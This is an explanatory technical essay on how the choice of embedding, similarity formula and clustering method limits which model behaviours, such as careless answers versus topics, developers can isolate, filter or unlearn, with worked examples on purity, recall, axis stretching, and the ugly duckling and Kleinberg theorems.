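# How the choice of similarity measure limits which behaviors can be isolated in language models

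## From grouping data to isolating a behavior

A similarity measure is a rule that scores how alike two examples are. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use these measures to sort training data that is too large for anyone to read. They often do this to isolate a behavior, which means separating it so that they can remove it or switch it off without losing much else. For example, they may want a model that knows no virology, or one that admits when it doesn't know the answer. A common approach is to group similar examples and then act on whole groups. Later steps tend not to distinguish between examples in the same group, so the choice of measure can limit which behaviors anyone can isolate, however well those steps work.

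### From a text to a group

First, a model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that represents it. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes embeddings as vectors whose closeness reflects similarity of meaning, and lists clustering, classification and retrieval among their main uses. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, a recipe for lentil soup sits closer to a recipe for bean stew than to a note on blood pressure. The usual measure of how alike two texts are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If each embedding is drawn as an arrow from a common origin, this measure depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths.

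Clustering uses such scores or distances to divide a whole dataset in advance. The best-known algorithm, k-means, starts with k centers and assigns every example to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of the examples assigned to it, and repeats both steps until little changes. This average is called the cluster's centroid, and new examples can be added to the cluster with the nearest centroid. Top-k retrieval instead starts from one query and returns the k examples most similar to it, without dividing the dataset first.

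A router determines which part of a system handles, or learns from, an example. *MMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that send each query to one of several AI models, includes a cluster-based router and a retrieval-based router. The cluster-based router finds the centroid nearest to the query and selects a model based on each model's average performance on that cluster. The retrieval-based router finds the query's k nearest neighbors by cosine distance and selects a model based on how well each one performed on those neighbors.

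In *SemiAdapt-Instruct*, McGiff, Mekaoui and colleagues (2026) combined nearly all of these pieces in one system. They pooled 509,174 instructions and answers from eight public datasets, embedded the training inputs with a small encoder, and used k-means to split them into 17 clusters. They then fine-tuned a model on each cluster, which means they trained an existing model further on more specific data. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and left the original model fixed. When a new instruction arrives, the router compares its embedding with the 17 centroids by cosine similarity and switches on the adapter of the closest cluster.

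McGiff and colleagues wanted a model that takes little compute to update, not a safer one, but their clusters show what such a system can separate. Most are subjects or types of task, such as clinical medicine, personal finance, JavaScript and mathematical reasoning. Someone could quickly switch off the clinical medicine adapter, but they couldn't switch off careless answers in the same way because no adapter corresponds to them.

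### Acting on the group

The bluntest thing a developer can do with a group of examples is delete it and train a model on the rest. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this a gold standard of unlearning, since the model never trains on the deleted data, but it takes a full new training run. Developers usually choose what to delete with a content filter, which judges each example by the content of its text. The filter can be as crude as a keyword list. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues set apart every children's story that contained a word such as "forest", "tree" or "woodland".

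Post-hoc unlearning takes less compute because it adjusts a finished model until the model does badly on the unwanted material. But Cloud and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a tiny number of examples can often bring the ability back.

A developer can also confine what the model learns from a group to some of its parameters. Each training example produces a gradient, the direction and size of the change that training on it would make to the parameters. Gradient routing applies an example's gradient only to chosen parts of the model, which the developer can later delete. Sometimes developers group data only to study it, for instance to learn what sorts of question a model gets wrong.

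### Topic, capability and disposition

The topic of a group of medical questions and answers is medicine, which is what the texts are about. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes topic from format, meaning a web page's style, intent and venue, so a tutorial and a forum thread can share a topic but differ in format. A capability is different from both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a list of symptoms.

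A disposition is a tendency in how a model acts, and it can appear under any topic. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for much the same thing and defines it as a systematic tendency in a model's behavior. It gives the example of a hypothetical system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The system could find the best allocation but doesn't because of its bias.

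One of the four propensities they measured is the model's readiness to answer questions about things it doesn't know or is unsure of. They wrote easy test questions so that a wrong choice would reflect the tendency more than a lack of skill. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks. This is decent evidence that a disposition carries over from task to task, but they had deliberately pushed their models toward one extreme or the other, and milder tendencies may be harder to detect. Some developers already test dispositions separately from capabilities. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the model's capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, and adds a preliminary evaluation of its undesirable propensities.

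Clusters of embeddings mostly follow topic. Wettig and colleagues sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into 24 topics, 24 formats and 24 k-means clusters. They compared the groupings using normalized mutual information, which ranges from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for a perfect match. The clusters scored about 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. Using 576 clusters changed the scores by at most 0.03. Format is not a disposition, but readers notice it at a glance, and the clusters barely tracked it. They would probably do no better on a property that is harder to see, such as whether a confident answer is correct.

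A different measure can give very different groups from the same data. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 test tasks from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. When it clustered the tasks by their text embeddings, 40% of the clusters contained tasks from more than one benchmark. The share rose to 81.2% when it clustered them by which of 18 models passed or failed each task.

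Some of that difference may be an artifact of missing data. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks, and Saban filled each blank with the model's average, which makes tasks from those three benchmarks look alike. But in a run that gave the text a small weight, science questions also clustered with math problems, and both came from benchmarks other than those three. So the effect is probably real, though it may be smaller than the two percentages suggest.

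### The union-of-groups condition

Each example x has a group label g(x), and B is the set of examples that show the behavior. If the later step receives only g(x), it must treat examples with the same label the same way, because it has no information that tells them apart. It can therefore remove only whole groups, so it can remove exactly B only if B is a union of whole groups.

Conversely, if B is a union of whole groups, the developer can remove exactly B by deleting every example that carries one of those groups' labels. If even one group contains examples from both inside and outside B, the developer cannot use the labels to remove exactly B.

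With K groups, the later step can pick out at most 2^K different sets of examples. McGiff and colleagues have 17 clusters, which allow at most 131,072 sets. Their 458,255 training examples have 2^458,255 subsets, so the later step can pick out only a tiny fraction of them.

Real methods receive little more than the label. Cloud and colleagues write that they typically choose which parameters an example may update based on where it falls in "a coarse partition", such as a set to forget and a set to retain. In Roland and colleagues' system, the label controls which modules learn from the data.

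The condition is much older than language models. Pawlak's *Rough Sets* illustrates it with a table of six patients that records headache, muscle pain and temperature. Two of the patients have a headache, no muscle pain and a high temperature, but only one of them has flu, so no rule that uses only those three columns can define flu. Another column, perhaps for a blood test, might separate the two patients.

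Pawlak handles this by bracketing the set between two others that the columns can define. The lower approximation contains the three of the six patients who, according to the table, definitely have flu given their symptoms. The upper approximation contains the five whose symptoms do not rule out flu. The two patients who differ only in their diagnosis are in the upper approximation but not the lower.

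### Purity and recall

Few behaviors match groups exactly. Purity and recall measure how far a cut is from exact. Let R be the set that the developer removes. Purity is the share of R that shows the behavior, |B ∩ R| / |R|. Recall is the share of the behavior's examples that R contains, |B ∩ R| / |B|. An exact cut scores 100% on both. Low purity means the developer removes good data along with the bad, and low recall means much of the bad data stays.

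Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 answers, 500 about cooking and 500 about medicine. In each half, 50 answers are confidently wrong and the other 450 are fine. A developer wants to remove the 100 wrong answers. If the answers are grouped by topic and only whole groups can be deleted, the developer has four options: delete nothing, the cooking answers, the medical answers, or both. The table compares the last three with a deletion based on reliability.

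| Group removed | Wrong answers removed | Good answers lost | Purity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 50 | 450 | 10% | 50% |
| Medicine | 50 | 450 | 10% | 50% |
| Both topics | 100 | 900 | 10% | 100% |
| Unreliable answers | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Deleting the medical cluster removes half of the wrong answers, but also 450 correct ones. Deleting 500 answers at random would, on average, give the same result. In Pawlak's terms, the lower approximation of the wrong answers is empty and the upper approximation is the whole dataset, because the topic alone is not enough to determine whether any answer is right or wrong.

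Standard clustering scores can hide this. *Evaluation of clustering*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, defines purity as the fraction of examples that belong to the most common class in their cluster. The cooking and medicine clusters have a purity of (450 + 450)/1,000 = 0.9 on reliability, which looks excellent, but a single cluster of all 1,000 answers would also score 0.9. Normalized mutual information is exactly 0 here, because knowing an answer's topic doesn't help predict whether it is right.

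Smaller clusters help only if the wrong answers are concentrated in some of them. Suppose the developer splits medicine into heart disease, skin conditions and so on, and a tenth of the answers in each are wrong. Every new cluster then has a purity of 10%, the same as the old one. If each answer is its own cluster, any set of answers is a union of clusters, and the condition rules out nothing. But the clustering then doesn't help identify the wrong answers, and someone still has to find them.

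Grouping by topic helps when the behavior occurs mostly in one topic. If 90 of the 100 wrong answers were medical, deleting the medical half would reach a recall of 90%, although purity would rise only to 18% and the developer would still lose 410 good answers. For a behavior that really is a topic, such as discussing medicine, grouping by topic is ideal and grouping by reliability fails, because it would put 450 of the medical answers in the reliable group and 50 in the unreliable one.

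A developer who has both labels can combine them to form four groups, then divide the data by either label. Wettig and colleagues combined topic and format in a similar way, but to choose training data. Their models averaged 54.6% on a set of standard tests when they used both, against 53.7% with topic alone and 53.4% with format alone. In the invented case, though, the hard part is getting a reliability label.

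### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the later step never goes back to the examples, but some methods do. In one experiment, Wettig and colleagues used the groups only to set how much text to take from each. A quality filter then scored the documents inside every group and kept the best. A developer could similarly have a fact-checker reread the 500 medical answers, delete the 50 wrong ones and keep the rest. Purity would rise from 10% to 100%, but recall would stay at 50%, because the wrong cooking answers are in a group that the fact-checker never opened. Rereading both groups would fix that, but then the clustering would be unnecessary. The fact-checker would also need to know enough medicine to spot a wrong answer in confident prose.

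The condition is also about sets of data, but what a model learns from labeled examples may generalize beyond them. Cloud and colleagues report that gradient routing on a narrow set of examples can localize capabilities relevant to a broader one. Roland and colleagues found that routing removed capabilities far better than filtering when the data was only partly labeled. Labels that miss examples at random still include some of each kind, but a developer who labels only the medical cluster misses every wrong cooking answer. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses a problem closer to the cooking one, in which monitors have systematic blind spots instead of random errors.

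## How a similarity measure decides what counts as alike

A similarity measure scores pairs of examples, and those scores determine where the boundaries between groups fall. The boundaries determine whether a behavior is a union of whole groups. A measure consists of the numbers that represent each text and the formula that compares them, and the numbers usually matter more.

### The formulas

Let x and y be two embeddings with d coordinates each, and let ‖x‖ = √(x·x) be the length of x. These are the usual ways to compare them:

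- Dot product: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d
- Cosine similarity: cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)
- Euclidean distance: ‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²)
- Weighted or Mahalanobis distance: √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y))

In the weighted distance, M is a table of weights with d rows and d columns. If only its diagonal entries are nonzero, the formula multiplies each coordinate's squared difference by a weight and adds the results. Off-diagonal entries let the formula weight combinations of coordinates too. When M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is ordinary Euclidean distance, as *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) notes. According to *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013), the name "Mahalanobis distance" comes from a 1936 work by Mahalanobis, whose distance accounted for correlations between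 features. Researchers now use the name for any weighted distance of this form.

Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the dot product can disagree about which vector is most similar to a query. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the candidates are (1, 1) and (10, 0). Euclidean distance ranks (1, 1) first, at a distance of 1 versus 9. Cosine similarity ranks (10, 0) first, with a score of 1 versus 0.71, because that vector points in the same direction as the query. The dot product also ranks (10, 0) first, with a score of 10 versus 1, partly because that vector is longer.

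The disagreement disappears if every vector has length one. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y = 1 + 1 − 2x·y = 2 − 2cos(x, y).

For two vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine, and the squared Euclidean distance rises from 0 to 4 as the cosine falls from 1 to −1. Cosine and distance therefore rank any set of candidates in the same order and return the same neighbors. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out this close relationship, and Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, proves that the neighbors are identical.

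Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are no longer equivalent in clustering when a group's vectors point in different directions, because averaging them makes a centroid shorter than one. For example, a unit vector could have a cosine of 0.80 to a centroid of length 0.9 and a cosine of 0.85 to a centroid of length 0.5. Cosine similarity assigns it to the shorter centroid. Euclidean distance assigns it to the longer one, because the squared distance is 0.37 to the longer centroid and 0.40 to the shorter. Changing the formula can therefore move examples near a boundary to a different group, but most others won't move. Changing the encoder, or the weight on each coordinate, can rearrange all the groups.

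### Stretching one axis

An invented encoder with two coordinates illustrates how a similarity measure determines which answers count as alike. The first coordinate is 1 for medicine and −1 for cooking. The second represents disposition and is 1 for careless and −1 for careful. A careless medical answer is encoded as q = (1, 1), a careful medical answer as a = (1, −1), and a careless cooking answer as b = (−1, 1).

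The difference between q and a is (0, 2), and the difference between q and b is (2, 0). Both squared distances are 4, so the careless medical answer, q, is as close to the careful medical answer, a, as to the careless cooking answer, b. Multiplying every topic coordinate by three gives q = (3, 1), a = (3, −1) and b = (−3, 1), and the squared distance from q becomes 4 to a and 36 to b. Multiplying the disposition coordinates by three instead makes these squared distances 36 and 4.

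| Axes | Squared distance, q to a | Squared distance, q to b | Cosine, q and a | Cosine, q and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they were | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic tripled | 4 | 36 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Disposition tripled | 36 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The nearest neighbor switches under both formulas, even though the text and the encoder's information about each answer are unchanged.

Changing which axis is tripled also changes the clusters. If we add a careful cooking answer at (−1, −1), we can split the four answers into the two clusters with the smallest total squared distance to their centroids, which is what k-means tries to find. With topic tripled, grouping by topic gives a total of 4 and grouping by disposition gives 36, so the clusters are medicine and cooking. With disposition tripled, the clusters are careless and careful. A developer who has to remove whole clusters could remove exactly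 the careless answers only in the second case.

Stretching an axis is equivalent to using a weighted distance. Tripling the topic axis multiplies its squared differences by nine, so M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Any valid M can be written as LᵀL, and *Nonlinear Metric Learning for kNN and SVMs through Geometric Transformations* (2015) shows that the weighted distance equals the Euclidean distance after multiplying every vector by L. An encoder that gives topic large coordinates therefore has a weighting built in, even if the developer uses plain cosine similarity.

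The example is simpler than a real case in two ways. First, it assumes that one axis represents disposition. If the encoder gave careless and careful answers the same second coordinate, tripling that coordinate would not separate them, and the developer would need another encoder or another kind of representation, such as each example's gradient. Second, it assumes that the developer knows which axis represents disposition. In a real embedding with hundreds of coordinates, carelessness may be spread over many of them, and nobody knows in advance which combination to stretch.

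### Choosing the weights

A developer who has labeled examples can use metric learning, which fits M so that pairs with the same disposition end up close together and other pairs end up far apart. This could produce the stretch in the example, but someone would first have to label enough careless and careful answers, which was the original difficulty.

When developers have no labels, they often try to put the coordinates on a similar scale. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in transformer language models, the type behind today's chatbots, a few coordinates with unusual averages and high variance "completely dominate cosine similarity". Standardizing each coordinate, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, keeps those few from outweighing the rest.

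Whitening goes further by also removing the correlations between coordinates, so that every direction has the same variance. A language model uses its unembedding vectors to score each possible next token. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) whitens these vectors because independent concepts then tend to lie at roughly right angles. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break vectors down into interpretable features, on a model's unembedding vectors. Without whitening, the features were completely different and had no apparent coherent meaning.

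But whitening puts topic and disposition on the same scale rather than favoring disposition. If the topic axis in the four answers is first tripled, whitening shrinks it back to the size of the disposition axis and restores the tie. That helps if a large topic axis was hiding a small disposition axis, but whitening also enlarges every other small axis, including any that hold only noise.

### When training leaves the weights open

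So far the encoder's coordinates have been fixed, but Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that some training methods don't fix them. They studied matrix factorization, a simple method for recommending items such as films. The data is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. Training finds two smaller tables, A and B, such that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of XA is a user's embedding, each row of B is an item's embedding, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings.

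The training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, adds a penalty on large numbers to the prediction error. One version penalizes the product of the two tables:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A and B appear only in the product ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged, because ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The predictions, the penalty and the objective therefore stay the same, but D rescales the axes of the item embeddings. The table of dot products between items changes from BBᵀ to BD⁻²Bᵀ, and the cosines between items change with it.

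Suppose the three answers from the example are items and a user's embedding is (6, 2). The user's scores for q, a and b are 8, 4 and −4. Tripling the items' first coordinate and dividing the user's by three makes the user (2, 2) and the items (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). This leaves the scores unchanged, but the cosine between q and a rises from 0 to 0.8, and the objective favors neither value.

Steck and colleagues also worked out some extreme cases, in which the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items. One choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item resembles only itself. Another makes the cosines between users the same as those computed from the raw data, as if the model had learned nothing about which users are alike.

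The other version of the objective penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

This removes the freedom to stretch. In the best solution, the users' coordinates on any axis have the same sum of squares as the items' coordinates on that axis. If that shared value is s, the axis adds 2s to the sum inside the penalty. Tripling the items' coordinates and dividing the users' by three would leave the predictions unchanged, but the axis would then add 9s + s/9, or about 9.1s. Any other stretch also adds more than 2s. The solution can still be rotated as a whole, but rotation doesn't affect cosines, so the cosines are unique. But Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the best similarities in practice.

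They then ran a simulation with known clusters. They assigned 1,000 items at random to five clusters, gave the items different popularities, and generated choices for 20,000 users who preferred some clusters to others. They trained models with 50 coordinates under both objectives. For the product penalty, they computed the items' cosines under three different rescalings. These gave very different patterns of similarity between items, even though they had deliberately avoided extreme rescalings, and the separate penalty gave yet another pattern. They compared the patterns by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the five clusters, so the simulation shows how much cosines can vary but doesn't measure how often they mislead.

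### How far the result reaches

The derivation covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties that each favor some scaling, but they didn't test this.

The mismatch seen in recommendations also occurs in embeddings of single words. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) explains that cosines stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling, but the training objective also permits other transformations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates a theorem about a broad family of models, including language models that write one token at a time. Under certain conditions on the variety of the vectors, two models in this family that give the same output probabilities must have the same final representations up to an invertible linear transformation.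 Such a transformation can stretch axes, so a language model's outputs alone don't determine the cosines between its internal vectors.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured how much this can matter in small image classifiers. Cain multiplied one layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer to cancel it, so every prediction stayed the same. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbor. With milder matrices, the ten nearest neighbors before and after had an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members) of about 0.72. Cain reads this as a change in 28% of neighbors, but two sets of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so the figure should be nearer 16%. Because Cain chose the matrices by hand, the experiment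 shows how much neighbors can change while predictions stay the same, not how much they change in ordinary training.

Bouhsine accepts the derivation by Steck and colleagues but objects that it applies little to encoders built for cosine similarity. CLIP, which embeds images and text, and the widely used sentence-transformers scale their vectors to length one during training. A stretch would normally change those lengths, so it can't be arbitrary in these models. Scaling the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

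The proof has a gap. If we scale q, a and b to length one, then multiply the topic axis by √1.5 and the disposition axis by √0.5, all three vectors still have length one, but the cosine between q and a rises from 0 to 0.5. The lengths stay the same only because each vector's coordinates are equal in size. For thousands of varied texts, a stretch that preserves every length probably doesn't exist, so the objection probably holds for real text encoders.

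Fixing the length of an encoder's vectors addresses only the objection that their cosines are arbitrary. The cosines can be perfectly reproducible and still mostly reflect topic, because fixing a vector's length doesn't determine how much of that length comes from topic and how much from disposition. This is probably the bigger problem for a developer who clusters texts with a purpose-built encoder. A developer who clusters a language model's internal vectors also has to worry about arbitrary scaling.

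### The ugly duckling theorem

A similarity measure could avoid favoring topic or disposition by counting every property that two things share equally, but it would then rate any two different things as equally similar. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. He called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling, after the Hans Christian Andersen story, because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar to each other as two swans are.

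The four kinds of answer are enough to show why. If properties can be combined with "and", "or" and "not", there is a property for every set of kinds, so the four kinds give 2⁴ = 16 properties. A careless medical answer and a careful medical answer share four of them: "medical", "medical or careless", "medical or careful", and the property that every answer has. A careless medical answer and a careful cooking answer also share four, although they differ in both subject and care. The first property is "careless and medical, or careful and cooking". The second and third each add one of the remaining kinds, and the fourth is the property that every answer has.

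Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* counts shared properties for any number of kinds. With n kinds there are 2ⁿ properties. Any two different kinds share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, and each has another 2ⁿ⁻² that the other lacks. If resemblance is the number of properties both kinds have divided by the number that at least one has, the resemblance between any two different kinds is 1/3.

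One response is to trim the list by denying that "careless and medical, or careful and cooking" is a real property, but Blumson argues that trimming often doesn't help. Dropping every property that nothing has leaves the answer at 1/3. Keeping only the most specific descriptions makes it 0 for every pair, because no two kinds share one. Blumson instead keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are.

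Giving the properties different weights breaks the tie. Suppose the only properties are "medical", "cooking", "careless" and "careful". With equal weights, the careless medical answer scores 1/3 with both the careful medical answer and the careless cooking answer. If the two topic properties count three times as much, it scores 3/5 with the careful medical answer and 1/7 with the careless cooking answer, so the weights have the same effect as stretching the topic axis.

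Which properties count as simple depends on the starting vocabulary, so giving simple properties more weight than contrived ones requires choosing a vocabulary first. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Roughly, something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" contrived.

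The theorem shows that a similarity measure can't work if it gives equal weight to every logical combination of properties. No working encoder does this, and its training makes some differences count more than others. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that similarity is useless or that all encoders are equally good. But it does mean that a developer can't defend a clustering just by saying that the examples are alike, and has to say in what respect they are alike.

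### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Suppose the developer has settled on a measure and has a distance for every pair of examples. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers what happens next. A clustering function takes those distances and returns a partition, which puts each example in exactly one cluster. Kleinberg proposes three properties that such a function might be expected to have:

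- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: every partition is possible for some set of distances. *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009), a blog post, explains this as having no bias that rules out a particular partition.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and increasing distances between clusters doesn't change the clusters.

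No clustering function can have richness, scale invariance and consistency together. A function with all three would, by richness, put every example in its own cluster for some set of distances, S, and put them all in one cluster for another set, T. Multiplying T by a large enough number makes every distance at least as big as the corresponding distance in S. By scale invariance, the examples must still form one cluster. But the same distances could also come from S by increasing distances between clusters, so by consistency every example must still be in its own cluster. These two results contradict each other whenever there are two or more examples.

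Scale invariance doesn't protect a clustering from the stretching problem, because it guarantees the same clusters only when all distances are multiplied by the same number, as in a switch from miles to kilometers. Tripling the topic axis triples the distance between q and b but leaves the distance between q and a unchanged, so a scale-invariant function can still return different clusters.

A clustering function can be useful without all three properties, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful clustering. K-means with a fixed number of clusters, for example, lacks richness. McGiff and colleagues asked for 17 clusters, so they could not have found 12. Fixing the number in advance may be a poor choice for some datasets, but it isn't contradictory. A developer can also use information beyond the distances, for instance by reading a sample from each cluster.

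Consistency is the easiest of the three to doubt. Suppose a cluster of medical answers contains careful and careless ones. If the careful answers move closer to each other and the careless ones do the same, while all other distances stay as they were, consistency requires the cluster to stay whole, because the only distances that changed were within it and they shrank. But the cluster now contains two tight clumps, and a developer looking for careless answers would want to split it.

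## What text embeddings capture and what they miss

When a developer clusters text with an off-the-shelf encoder, the encoder's training determines how much topic, tone and accuracy affect the clusters. The encoder learns this mostly from pairs of texts that it is trained to place close together, and the two texts in a pair nearly always share a subject.

### Training on pairs

Most encoders learn through contrastive training. Each example contains a text q, a positive p⁺ that should end up near it, and some negatives that should end up further away. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the usual training objective, or loss:

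L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σₚ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum covers the positive and every negative, sim is a score such as cosine similarity, and τ is a small constant. The loss is near zero when the positive scores well above all the negatives.

Sun and colleagues describe three main sources of pairs. Similarity datasets contain sentence pairs that people have scored for closeness of meaning. Entailment datasets record whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of the entailed pairs are little more than rewordings, such as two descriptions of a boy doing a skateboard trick. Search datasets pair a query with a passage that answers it. An encoder can do well on all of these mostly by matching subject matter, and few of the pairs depend on a writer's attitude or intent.

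Many training runs use the other texts in the same batch as negatives, and these often don't help because most are about something else. Suppose τ is 0.05 and a careful medical answer has a cosine of 0.8 with its positive. If the only negative is a recipe with a cosine of 0.3, the loss is about 0.00005, and the encoder learns almost nothing from the example. If the negative is instead a careless medical answer with a cosine of 0.78, the loss is about 0.51, and the encoder has to learn how the two answers differ.

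*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured how much the choice of training negatives affects how well an encoder detects factual differences between answers. The average AUC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was 0.679 for the untrained encoder, 0.705 after training with negatives from other questions, and 0.759 after training with wrong answers to the same question.

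Developers of current encoders use harder negatives. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three training stages: contrastive training on broad data, search training with hard negatives taken from search rankings, and training on a mix of tasks. Passages that rank well for a query usually share its subject, so the encoder has to learn more than topic to identify the passage that answers the query. But learning to do this is different from learning whether a writer was careful.

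Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, argues that contrastive training actively shrinks some differences. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" differ by only one word, so they are close to ideal positive pairs, which training pulls together. That probably goes too far, because entailment datasets also label contradictions, which developers can use as negatives. The encoder that Adeola (2026) started from in *Focus On Facts* gave entailed sentence pairs an average cosine of 0.52 and contradictory pairs 0.30. But contradictory pairs in that dataset often describe different activities, so the gap doesn't show that the encoder separates praise from criticism.

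*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) proves that clusters follow topic for an older, simpler kind of embedding, made by averaging word vectors. The proof assumes that each document is a mixture of topics, that each topic is a set of word probabilities, and that a writer draws every word independently from the mixture. With suitable word vectors, the embedding is then an invertible linear function of the topic mixture, so a cluster is a set of documents with similar mixtures. A "topic" can be any pattern of word use, so hedging could count as one if careful writers use distinctive words. But swapping a correct dose for a wrong one barely changes the mixture. Transformer embeddings also depend on word order, which this model ignores, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

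### Tests of implied meaning

Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models on meaning that a text conveys without stating it. "Sam quit smoking", for instance, presupposes that Sam used to smoke. Their seven datasets cover what an utterance implies, where a speaker stands, and what a text reveals about social attitudes. They recast the datasets into three formats:

- Classification: a simple classifier learns from labeled embeddings and then labels new ones. This covers all four datasets on stance and social attitudes, and eight of the 14 tasks on utterances.
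- Pair classification: the similarity between two embeddings determines whether the texts agree. Only one task uses this format.
- Zero-shot classification: the text and question share one embedding, each candidate answer has its own, and the answer with the highest similarity wins. Five tasks use it.

They compared the models with random guessing and with a bag-of-tokens baseline, which records the tokens in a text but ignores their order. The best model differs from row to row in this table of accuracies.

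| Dataset | Guessing | Bag of tokens | Best embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | 48.5% | 56.5% | 80.3% |
| Presupposition | 54.1% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Reference | 38.8% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| Political stance | 51.3% | 73.4% | 83.7% |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Social bias | 59.2% | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Political leaning of news | 34.5% | 41.6% | 71.5% |
| Average | 44.8% | 62.2% | 75.2% |

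The best models beat the baseline by 13 points on average and by 30 on political leaning. The gain on implicit hate speech was only 7.5 points, and vocabulary alone was enough for most of the performance on that task. Sun and colleagues call the gains over the baseline marginal, which is fair for S-BERT, the smallest model, with its average of 64.8%, but understates the gains of the best models.

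The sarcasm task is hard to interpret. The bag of tokens scored 12.5%, while guessing scored 51%, and 10 of the 14 models also scored below guessing. Scores as far below chance as 12.5% usually come from something odd in the data, such as near-identical texts with opposite labels.

Sun and colleagues concede that the failure is uneven. They think embeddings do better when particular words or phrasings accompany an implied meaning, and worse when a reader needs context or knowledge of the speaker to understand it. If so, a disposition with its own vocabulary, such as flattery, should be easier to find than one without, such as giving wrong doses in a confident tone.

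They also answer two objections: that surface meaning may be enough for search and clustering, and that a large language model could handle anything subtler. They reply that embeddings often come first in a system and determine what the later parts receive. If an embedding loses a speaker's stance, a more capable model later in the system may never receive the relevant texts. This is a good reply for systems that retrieve or filter texts before reading them, but it is weaker when a developer can have a language model read everything.

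### Recoverable from an embedding but faint in its distances

Most of these tests train a classifier on labels, so they show whether a trait can be recovered from an embedding. K-means uses no labels and groups texts by raw distance, so it can find a trait only if the trait also changes those distances enough to be noticeable alongside the effects of everything else in the text.

Naser Moghadasi tested how well linear probes and cosine similarity distinguish positive from negative film reviews, using 11 encoders. A linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, identified the sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy. But the average cosine between two reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments. When reviews were ranked by cosine, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the encoder with the 91.3% probe, scored 64.3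 out of 100 for placing those with matching sentiment first. A random order would have scored about 50.

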